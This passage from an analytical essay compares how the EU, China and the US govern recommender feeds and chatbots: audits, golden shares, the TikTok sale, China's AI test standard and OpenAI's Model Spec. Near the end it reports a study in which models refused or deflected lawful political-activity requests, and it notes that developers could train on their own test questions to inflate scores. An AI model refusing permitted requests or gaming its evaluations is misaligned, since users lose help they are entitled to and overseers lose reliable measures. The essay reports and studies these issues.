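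Other critics worry more about the auditors' power. The Centre for Competition Policy's *CCP Response to EC Consultation on DSA Delegated Regulation on Audits* points out that few firms can handle audits this large and that the law sets no benchmarks for its broad categories of risk. The auditors may therefore end up setting the standards. Terzis and Veale (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, fear that ambitious research methods will not survive the "standardising grip of traditional auditors".

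The published audits don't look like the work of firms that are afraid to criticize their clients. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives the results of the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published audits | 19 | 21 |
| Audits with a negative opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
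| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

The second and last rows are compatible because a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform fails one of 50 audited duties, only 2 percent of its ratings are negative. Auditors also found continuing problems with how platforms reduce systemic risks, the part of the law where Laux and colleagues' argument matters most.

The fall from 11 to 6 percent has at least two possible explanations. Platforms may have fixed what the first auditors criticized, or auditors may have become more lenient as they got to know their clients. The percentages come from KPMG, itself an audit firm, and the second round included four new platforms. A missing line in a transparency report also counts as much as a careless assessment of harm to teenagers. A better test would compare each auditor's opinion on the risk duties with what the Commission later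 found at the same platform. If auditors had repeatedly approved assessments that the Commission then rejected, and had kept those clients, the case for capture would be much stronger.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, wants more "adversarial" audits, in which outsiders test a platform without a contract with it. The group conducts such audits itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the argument is sound because an auditor who doesn't depend on the platform for fees has less to lose by criticizing it. However, an independent auditor usually sees less of the system.

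Platforms also influence what auditors check. In 2025 the EU brought two voluntary codes, one on hate speech and one on disinformation, into the DSA's framework. Auditors will assess the commitments in these codes only for companies that have signed, so a platform can shorten its audit by not signing.

Kausche and Weiss's *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* traces what Google and Meta did from the announcement of the DSA in 2020 to its adoption in 2022. It concludes that large platforms captured the law before there was anything to audit, by exploiting how much more they knew than the regulators. The law does leave a great deal to the platforms' judgment, but officials who had never seen how a recommender works internally had few alternatives. An industry in full control would also be unlikely to have accepted fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. Tracing the companies'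 actions can show that they tried to weaken the law, but it is much harder to show that a stricter law would have passed without them.

### Standards and subsidies in China

Chinese regulators depend on companies' knowledge too. ByteDance's employees reportedly had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors, and an agency that needs such explanations can't easily write a technical standard alone. Article 5 of the Provisions encourages industry bodies to set standards and guide companies in improving their services. Companies also help draft national standards. The national specification for protecting personal information, for example, lists units of Alibaba and Tencent among its drafters.

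Platform engineers know which requirements are practical, so their participation in drafting a rule is not evidence of capture. Researchers could look for capture by comparing successive drafts. It would be suspicious if requirements that the largest platforms disliked kept disappearing, or if new ones appeared that only those platforms could afford to meet.

Local governments also pay companies to register algorithms. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per algorithm. The Provisions' maximum fine for failing to file is 100,000 yuan, a tenth of that. Paying per algorithm gives companies a reason to split one system into several filings. Most companies in the national registry have filed only one algorithm, which suggests that such splitting is not widespread, though Shenzhen may differ.

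Pi and colleagues treat the subsidies as industrial policy that encourages companies to comply and attracts AI firms to the city. The city and the companies both gain, and nothing suggests that either has weakened the rule. Officials would weaken it if they accepted incomplete filings so that local companies could collect the subsidies.

### Who may influence opinion in China

Article 14 of the Provisions forbids platforms from manipulating rankings to influence opinion, but Articles 6 and 11 require them to favour approved values in the same lists. The rules are consistent only if platforms may manipulate rankings for purposes the state approves and no others.

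The Provisions place no matching limit on officials. No article in DigiChina's translation forbids an official from asking a platform to remove a topic. Article 30 lets anyone report a violation, but reports go to the departments that supervise the platforms, and one of those departments may have made the request.

Bundtzen (2022), in *What China’s Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, accuses China of "hijacking the policy reasoning of digital governance". The criticism is fair, because the Provisions combine political control with the language of user protection. But "capture" is the wrong word for Article 11, because officials who use the article to promote the Party are using it for its stated purpose. The objection to Article 11 is that the state has no right to pursue that purpose.

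The word "capture" fits better when officials depart from a purpose the state has declared. An example would be using Article 18, which protects minors, to remove students' complaints about a school. The word also fits better when officials use their power for private gain. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced Lu Wei, who had run the CAC in its early years, to 14 years in prison for taking about 32 million yuan in bribes. The Party itself treated this as a betrayal of its purposes. The published case shows that the people who supervise platforms can be bribed, though it does not establish that Lu sold places in any ranking.

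Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the state influence inside a company. A state-backed investor buys a small stake, usually 1 percent, and receives far more rights than a stake of that size would normally carry. In 2021 an investor linked to the CAC took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar investor had bought 1 percent of a Weibo unit the year before. Weibo has told shareholders that this investor can appoint a director and veto certain content decisions.

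The shares create two risks. The first is that a regulator with a stake in a company may go easy on it, although 1 percent of the profits is a weak incentive and the CAC punished both Weibo and ByteDance's Toutiao over their trending lists in 2025. The second, more serious risk is that a director can privately ask for a change to the ranking. The state has declared its general aim, but users cannot find out whether a particular request was made, or whether it served the Party's policy or one official's career.

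### The sale of TikTok's American business

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the app's American operations. Legislators feared that China's government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data and influence what they saw. The law permits a sale only if it ends any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

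The deadline was 19 January 2025, and the president could extend it once, by up to 90 days, if binding agreements for a sale were in place. President Trump issued five orders that delayed enforcement for a year. The attorney general sent letters to companies such as Apple and Google about their continued business with TikTok. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, says the letters rest on a "radical theory of presidential power" that lets a president set aside Congress's decisions on foreign affairs.

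On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app. Fortune (2025) and DW give the ownership agreed the month before:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake | 15% |
| MGX, of Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |

ByteDance's share is just under 20 percent, the level at which the law treats foreign ownership as control. China's golden shares show that the size of a stake is not a reliable measure of the power it gives its holder, so the agreement about the recommender matters more than the size of ByteDance's share.

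ByteDance still owns TikTok's algorithm and licenses it to the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data. The venture says it has authority over moderation and over trust and safety policies. ByteDance subsidiaries still run advertising, marketing and online shopping. In a recommender like X's, retraining changes the predictions of what users will do, but people separately set how much weight each prediction gets. Nobody has published who sets those weights for TikTok in the United States, and therefore who chooses the objective.

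In a May 2026 letter, Senator Ed Markey asked the venture whether the licence covers ranking and feed assembly, which functions ByteDance still controls, and whether the retraining includes the core recommender (Markey 2026). He also doubted that the venture could find hidden manipulation by inspecting an estimated two billion lines of code. Oracle once estimated that a review would take three years. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change how it works without ByteDance's agreement.

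The administration says the separation is real. In July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explained in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) why federal employees could now use the app on government phones. It concluded that the venture operates independently and that retraining makes the recommender the venture's own work. But it relied for these facts on a letter from the venture's general counsel, much as the DSA starts from a platform's account of its own risks.

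The safeguards are also largely old. According to Fortune (2026), the deal follows the outline of Project Texas, a 2023 plan in which ByteDance offered to store data in the United States, create an independent board and let officials examine the code. The main difference is who owns the company. Markey recalls that in 2024, when the government was defending the law in court, a Justice Department official rejected code review because it could not rule out malicious use. The government has since accepted the same kind of protection. Congress wanted the change in ownership, but it also wanted cooperation over the algorithm to end.

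A former TikTok employee and two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors have challenged the deal in court. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that the buyers or their leaders had given millions to the president's political projects or invested billions in his businesses. They also say that he rejected an offer worth $6 billion more. No court has tested these allegations, and the people making them say the deal cost them money.

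The government will also benefit. Bloomberg Law's *US to Receive $10 Billion Fee for TikTok Deal, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the investors will pay a fee of around $10 billion. They have already paid $2.5 billion of it to the Treasury, and the administration says the president's role in saving the app justifies the charge (TheWrap's *Trump Administration Poised to Pocket $10 Billion Fee for Brokering TikTok Deal*). The government therefore earned more by approving the sale than by finding that it broke the law, although money for the Treasury is not a private gain.

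There is much less evidence that the new owners have changed the feed. Days after the takeover, users complained that they could not post criticism of Trump or the immigration agency ICE, or that nobody saw such posts. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* counted public posts and views for several keywords. Posts mentioning "ice", "trump" and "epstein" fell almost to zero on 25 January, but so did posts mentioning "recipe" and "oscar", and the numbers soon recovered. That pattern fits the server outage TikTok reported.

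The researchers could not see personal feeds, so they could not rule out a change to the recommender. Their method would also miss a platform that hid anti-Trump posts while promoting pro-Trump posts with the same keywords. They also warn that false accusations can do harm, because a company that expects to be called biased anyway has less to lose by becoming biased.

A study of whether TikTok's new owners changed its recommendations would need a good baseline from before they took over. Researchers using automated accounts found that TikTok showed a disproportionate number of videos against the Democrats during the 2024 election, when ByteDance still owned the whole app. One of them told PsyPost that the finding was "a pattern in outcomes, not intent", and differences in what political creators uploaded could explain it. A tilt towards Republicans in 2026 would therefore not by itself show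 that the new owners caused it.

The case for capture is strongest on the first two points of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Congress stated the public purpose in the law, and the executive approved an arrangement that appears to fall short of it. It is still disputed whether the executive did so to reward allies, and nobody has shown that the president's supporters gained any advantage in the feed.

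### Safeguards and signs that they have failed

| Safeguard | Form of capture it addresses | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Mainly by office-holders | Enforcement depends on a company's political connections |
| Published reasons | Both | Officials accept what they earlier rejected and don't explain why |
| Researchers' access to data | Both | Outsiders find serious harms that paid auditors missed, or cannot get the data to look |
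| Courts | Both | Nobody affected can bring a case, or the ruling comes too late to matter |

None of the three governments has a fully independent regulator for the largest platforms. The CAC's head is also a senior propaganda official, and the American law left the decisive judgment to the president. The European Commission enforces the DSA and also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government objects to the law. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, recommends giving enforcement to an independent EU agency. That would help much more against political pressure than against pressure from companies. The agency would need staff who understand recommenders, and many such people have worked for a platform or might want to, so it would also need rules on staff moving between the agency and the platforms.

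Published reasons help most when they cover the facts that matter. The Justice Department published its legal argument about TikTok, but Markey was still asking for a copy of the licence in May. China's Provisions require officials to give reasons for refusing a filing, but not for issuing an instruction about a ranking. The EU publishes more, but leaves out passages that platforms consider confidential.

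Access to data lets outsiders check those reasons. In July 2025 the Commission adopted detailed rules on how approved researchers can obtain platforms' internal data, and Compact expects auditors to examine whether platforms comply. Two simple measures of success would be how many requests platforms grant and how long researchers wait. The Good Authority researchers, who had no comparable right in the United States, write that TikTok doesn't make enough data available to study its recommender closely.

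Courts can overrule a regulator or a president, but only if someone is entitled to sue. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the judges to dismiss the TikTok case, arguing that the engineers had filed too late and lacked standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy (Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* lists the case as ongoing. If the judges agree with the department, they will not decide whether licensing ByteDance's algorithm is the cooperation that Congress prohibited.

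## Instructions about values for language models

A chatbot asked why a dam failed writes a few paragraphs of new text instead of listing videos. The language model behind it produces that text a word or part of a word at a time, and its developers influence the result in several ways. They choose the texts the model learns from, have people or other software rate its answers, and then train it further to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. They can also add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and filters that block certain questions or replies. Deciding which answers deserve a high rating is the nearest equivalent to setting the weights on likes and shares in a feed, and governments now want to influence that decision too.

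### China's 2023 measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who offers generative AI to the public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes ethnic hatred, and requires steps against discrimination. The duty to promote particular content is weaker than in the recommendation rules. Article 5 only encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content, so a chatbot need not bring up Party policy when a user asks about an unrelated topic.

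In other respects the measures are stricter. Article 9 makes the company responsible as the producer of what its model writes, whereas a video app mostly distributes what other people have made. Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, report to the authorities, and correct the fault by means such as further training, so one bad answer can change how the model answers all users.

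An earlier draft, from April 2023, was stricter. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, it would have required every model to undergo a government safety review and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final text covers only services open to the public, and it requires companies to take effective measures towards its goals rather than meet them in every case. That was a sensible concession, since no developer can check every answer in advance.

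Large models also go through a separate, more demanding track in the algorithm registry. Companies submit their rules for labelling training data, lists of blocked keywords and test questions. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the official tests and consultations that follow.

Since July 2026, China has directly restricted the objectives of AI companions. Companies that offer them may not make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun. A chatbot trained to keep people talking has much the same objective as a feed that maximizes viewing time.

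### A value with a pass mark

The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) explains how a developer could check whether an answer upholds core socialist values, which none of these rules does. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, including subversion, harm to the national image and threats to social stability. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern matters such as trade secrets, privacy and accuracy in sensitive services like medical information.

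An appendix describes how to test a service:

| What the tester checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items of each kind | At least 96% free of illegal or harmful content |
| The model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
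| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly and uses to help filter training data and detect forbidden questions.

If reviewers find a listed risk in 130 of 1,000 answers, the model scores 87 percent and fails. Its developer can write acceptable answers to the questions it got wrong, train it on them, and retest it until no more than 100 answers fail. The standard suggests using test questions to optimize the model and then retesting. An engineer working on a recommender gets no such feedback, because nothing in the Provisions shows whether adding 0.1 to the score of a patriotic video is enough.

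The cap on refusals applies to questions a model should answer, which include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot comply by keeping its chatbot silent on such subjects. This protects users from blanket censorship. But the answers must also avoid harming the national image, and the safest way to do that is to stay close to the official account.

The numbers are less exact than they look, because companies write the test questions and the grading criteria, and so have to decide what harms the national image. An answer that blames officials for the dam's failure might pass at one company and fail at another. A company could also train its model on the same questions it will later use to test it, and a high score would then be little evidence of how the model answers other questions.

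The score also counts every risk equally. A model that gives away private information in 100 of 1,000 answers gets the same 90 percent as one that harms the national image in 100, though a CAC official is unlikely to see them as equally good. The question bank roughly weights the risks, because it must contain at least 50 questions for each risk to core values and each kind of discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others.

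The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, means that it is recommended, not mandatory, but according to Pi and colleagues it is in practice the benchmark for filing a large model. Its drafters included Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei, which may help explain why developers can work with it. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology nevertheless doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

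### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has tried to influence language models' values through government purchasing. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on race and gender. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking", meaning they give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", meaning they do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

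Companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the order, but China's 2023 measures apply to any company with a public chatbot there. Trump still hoped for a wider effect, and at the signing he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Developers may also find it cheaper to train one model for everyone than a separate one for officials.

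Some of the complaints behind the order are sound. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in historical images, which is a mistake by anyone's standards. But its definition of DEI also covers the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars argue about how much these concepts explain, and a model has to incorporate them to set out the evidence on both sides. Brookings, a Washington research institute, asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice. The order also names a dogma of only one political side, so it does badly if we imagine the government and the opposition trading places.

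In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which tells agencies how to apply the order. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It sets no question bank or pass mark. Agencies must request a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the system prompt, details of any changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the vendor's own bias tests. One such test uses pairs of prompts, such as requests for speeches for and against a tax cut.

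The order allows companies to comply by disclosing the judgments built into their models, so a model with a declared slant might qualify. If a vendor breaches the contract and does not fix the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organization was among those that warned the budget office about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust denial talking points. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok campaigns for stricter rules, but the case illustrates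 the danger that officials can enforce an undefined neutrality requirement against one vendor and overlook another.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its instructions about values for its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, posted on 29 October 2026, announces a version organized around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people want and helping them pursue it.

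The order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec is clearer than the order of its values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This "chain of command" determines whose instruction prevails. But if a furious user asks for a resignation letter, respect for the user's agency favours writing it at once, while care favours suggesting a night's sleep first. Only one person has given an instruction, so the chain of command doesn't determine how hard the model should press the suggestion.

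Examples could fill that gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles would support anyway, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI also says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Spec therefore describes the company's aims, and only testing the models can show how they behave. The Spec does better than China's Provisions or the DSA on the first of the four tests of legitimacy, whether the objective is public. Only OpenAI can revise the document, though outsiders can criticize it.

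### What Chinese and American models refuse

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Some requests were for help expressing an opinion and others for help organizing people, and each group included requests that supported the government and requests that opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government, and there were 216 prompts in all. Four of the models were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table gives the share of English requests they refused.

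| | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizing people (all settings) | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion (all settings) | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. American models were also more reluctant when the request concerned China, but the difference was much smaller.

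The Chinese models were also reluctant to help the government's supporters. They refused 53.7 percent of requests to organize people in the government's favour, compared with 23.6 percent of requests to express a favourable opinion. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about crowds than about criticism. The standard's ban on undermining social stability could also lead to such refusals if a cautious company applies it to any gathering.

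The experiment can't establish that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design. Liu and colleagues cite research that found state-controlled media in training data and showed that such material makes a model's answers more favorable to the leaders and institutions it praises. A company could therefore produce a slanted model without anyone telling it to.

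The Chinese models were also not clearly more restrictive about politics in general. In a separate test with harmful requests, the gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for others. With only eight models, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

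Counting refusals can also miss many deflections, in which a model hedges heavily or recommends official channels without openly refusing. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 percent of the political requests, up from 2 percent in English. A company whose model deflects requests could meet the standard's 5 percent cap on refusals and still leave users without help.

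### One answer in place of a list

Regulating language models raises several of the same problems as regulating recommenders. "National image" and "ideological dogma" are as open to interpretation as "positive energy", and companies do most of the interpreting. How a language model balances values is even harder to see than how a recommender does. X could publish the number by which it multiplies a predicted like, but a language model often has many billions of numbers, called weights, and no single one stands for patriotism or care. Some companies let anyone download the weights. Outsiders can then run the model, but they can't read its priorities from the weights and have to ask it matched questions instead, as Liu and colleagues did.

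The form of the output makes a greater difference. Friedmann (2026) explains in *Great Disappearance Acts* that traditional search engines offer a list of links, while generative systems combine material into one answer. If a feed puts the official video about the dam first and an engineer's criticism third, a patient user will still find the criticism, but a user can't scroll to criticism that a chatbot has left out of its answer. Liu and colleagues note that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who made a request sees the refusal. A model's restrictions also affect private tasks that content moderation never affected, such as drafting a petition.

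Users have no simple equivalent of an unpersonalized feed either. Switching off a chatbot's memory stops it from using saved information about them, but the values it acquired in training remain, and an answer can't be sorted by date as a feed can. The best substitutes are links to sources and a second opinion from another model. The American guidance mentions tools for both among the features that agencies may ask vendors about. A second opinion is less useful in China, because every public chatbot must follow the same measures, and Article 20 lets the authorities block foreign services that don't.

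People outside China can choose among models from several countries, but a foreign model may come with its government's restrictions. Restrictions that a company applies through filters on its own service do not affect someone who downloads the model and runs it independently, while those trained into the weights are present in every copy. Liu and colleagues could not determine whether the restrictions they observed came from filters or weights, so it remains unclear how far China's instructions affect downloaded copies of its models.
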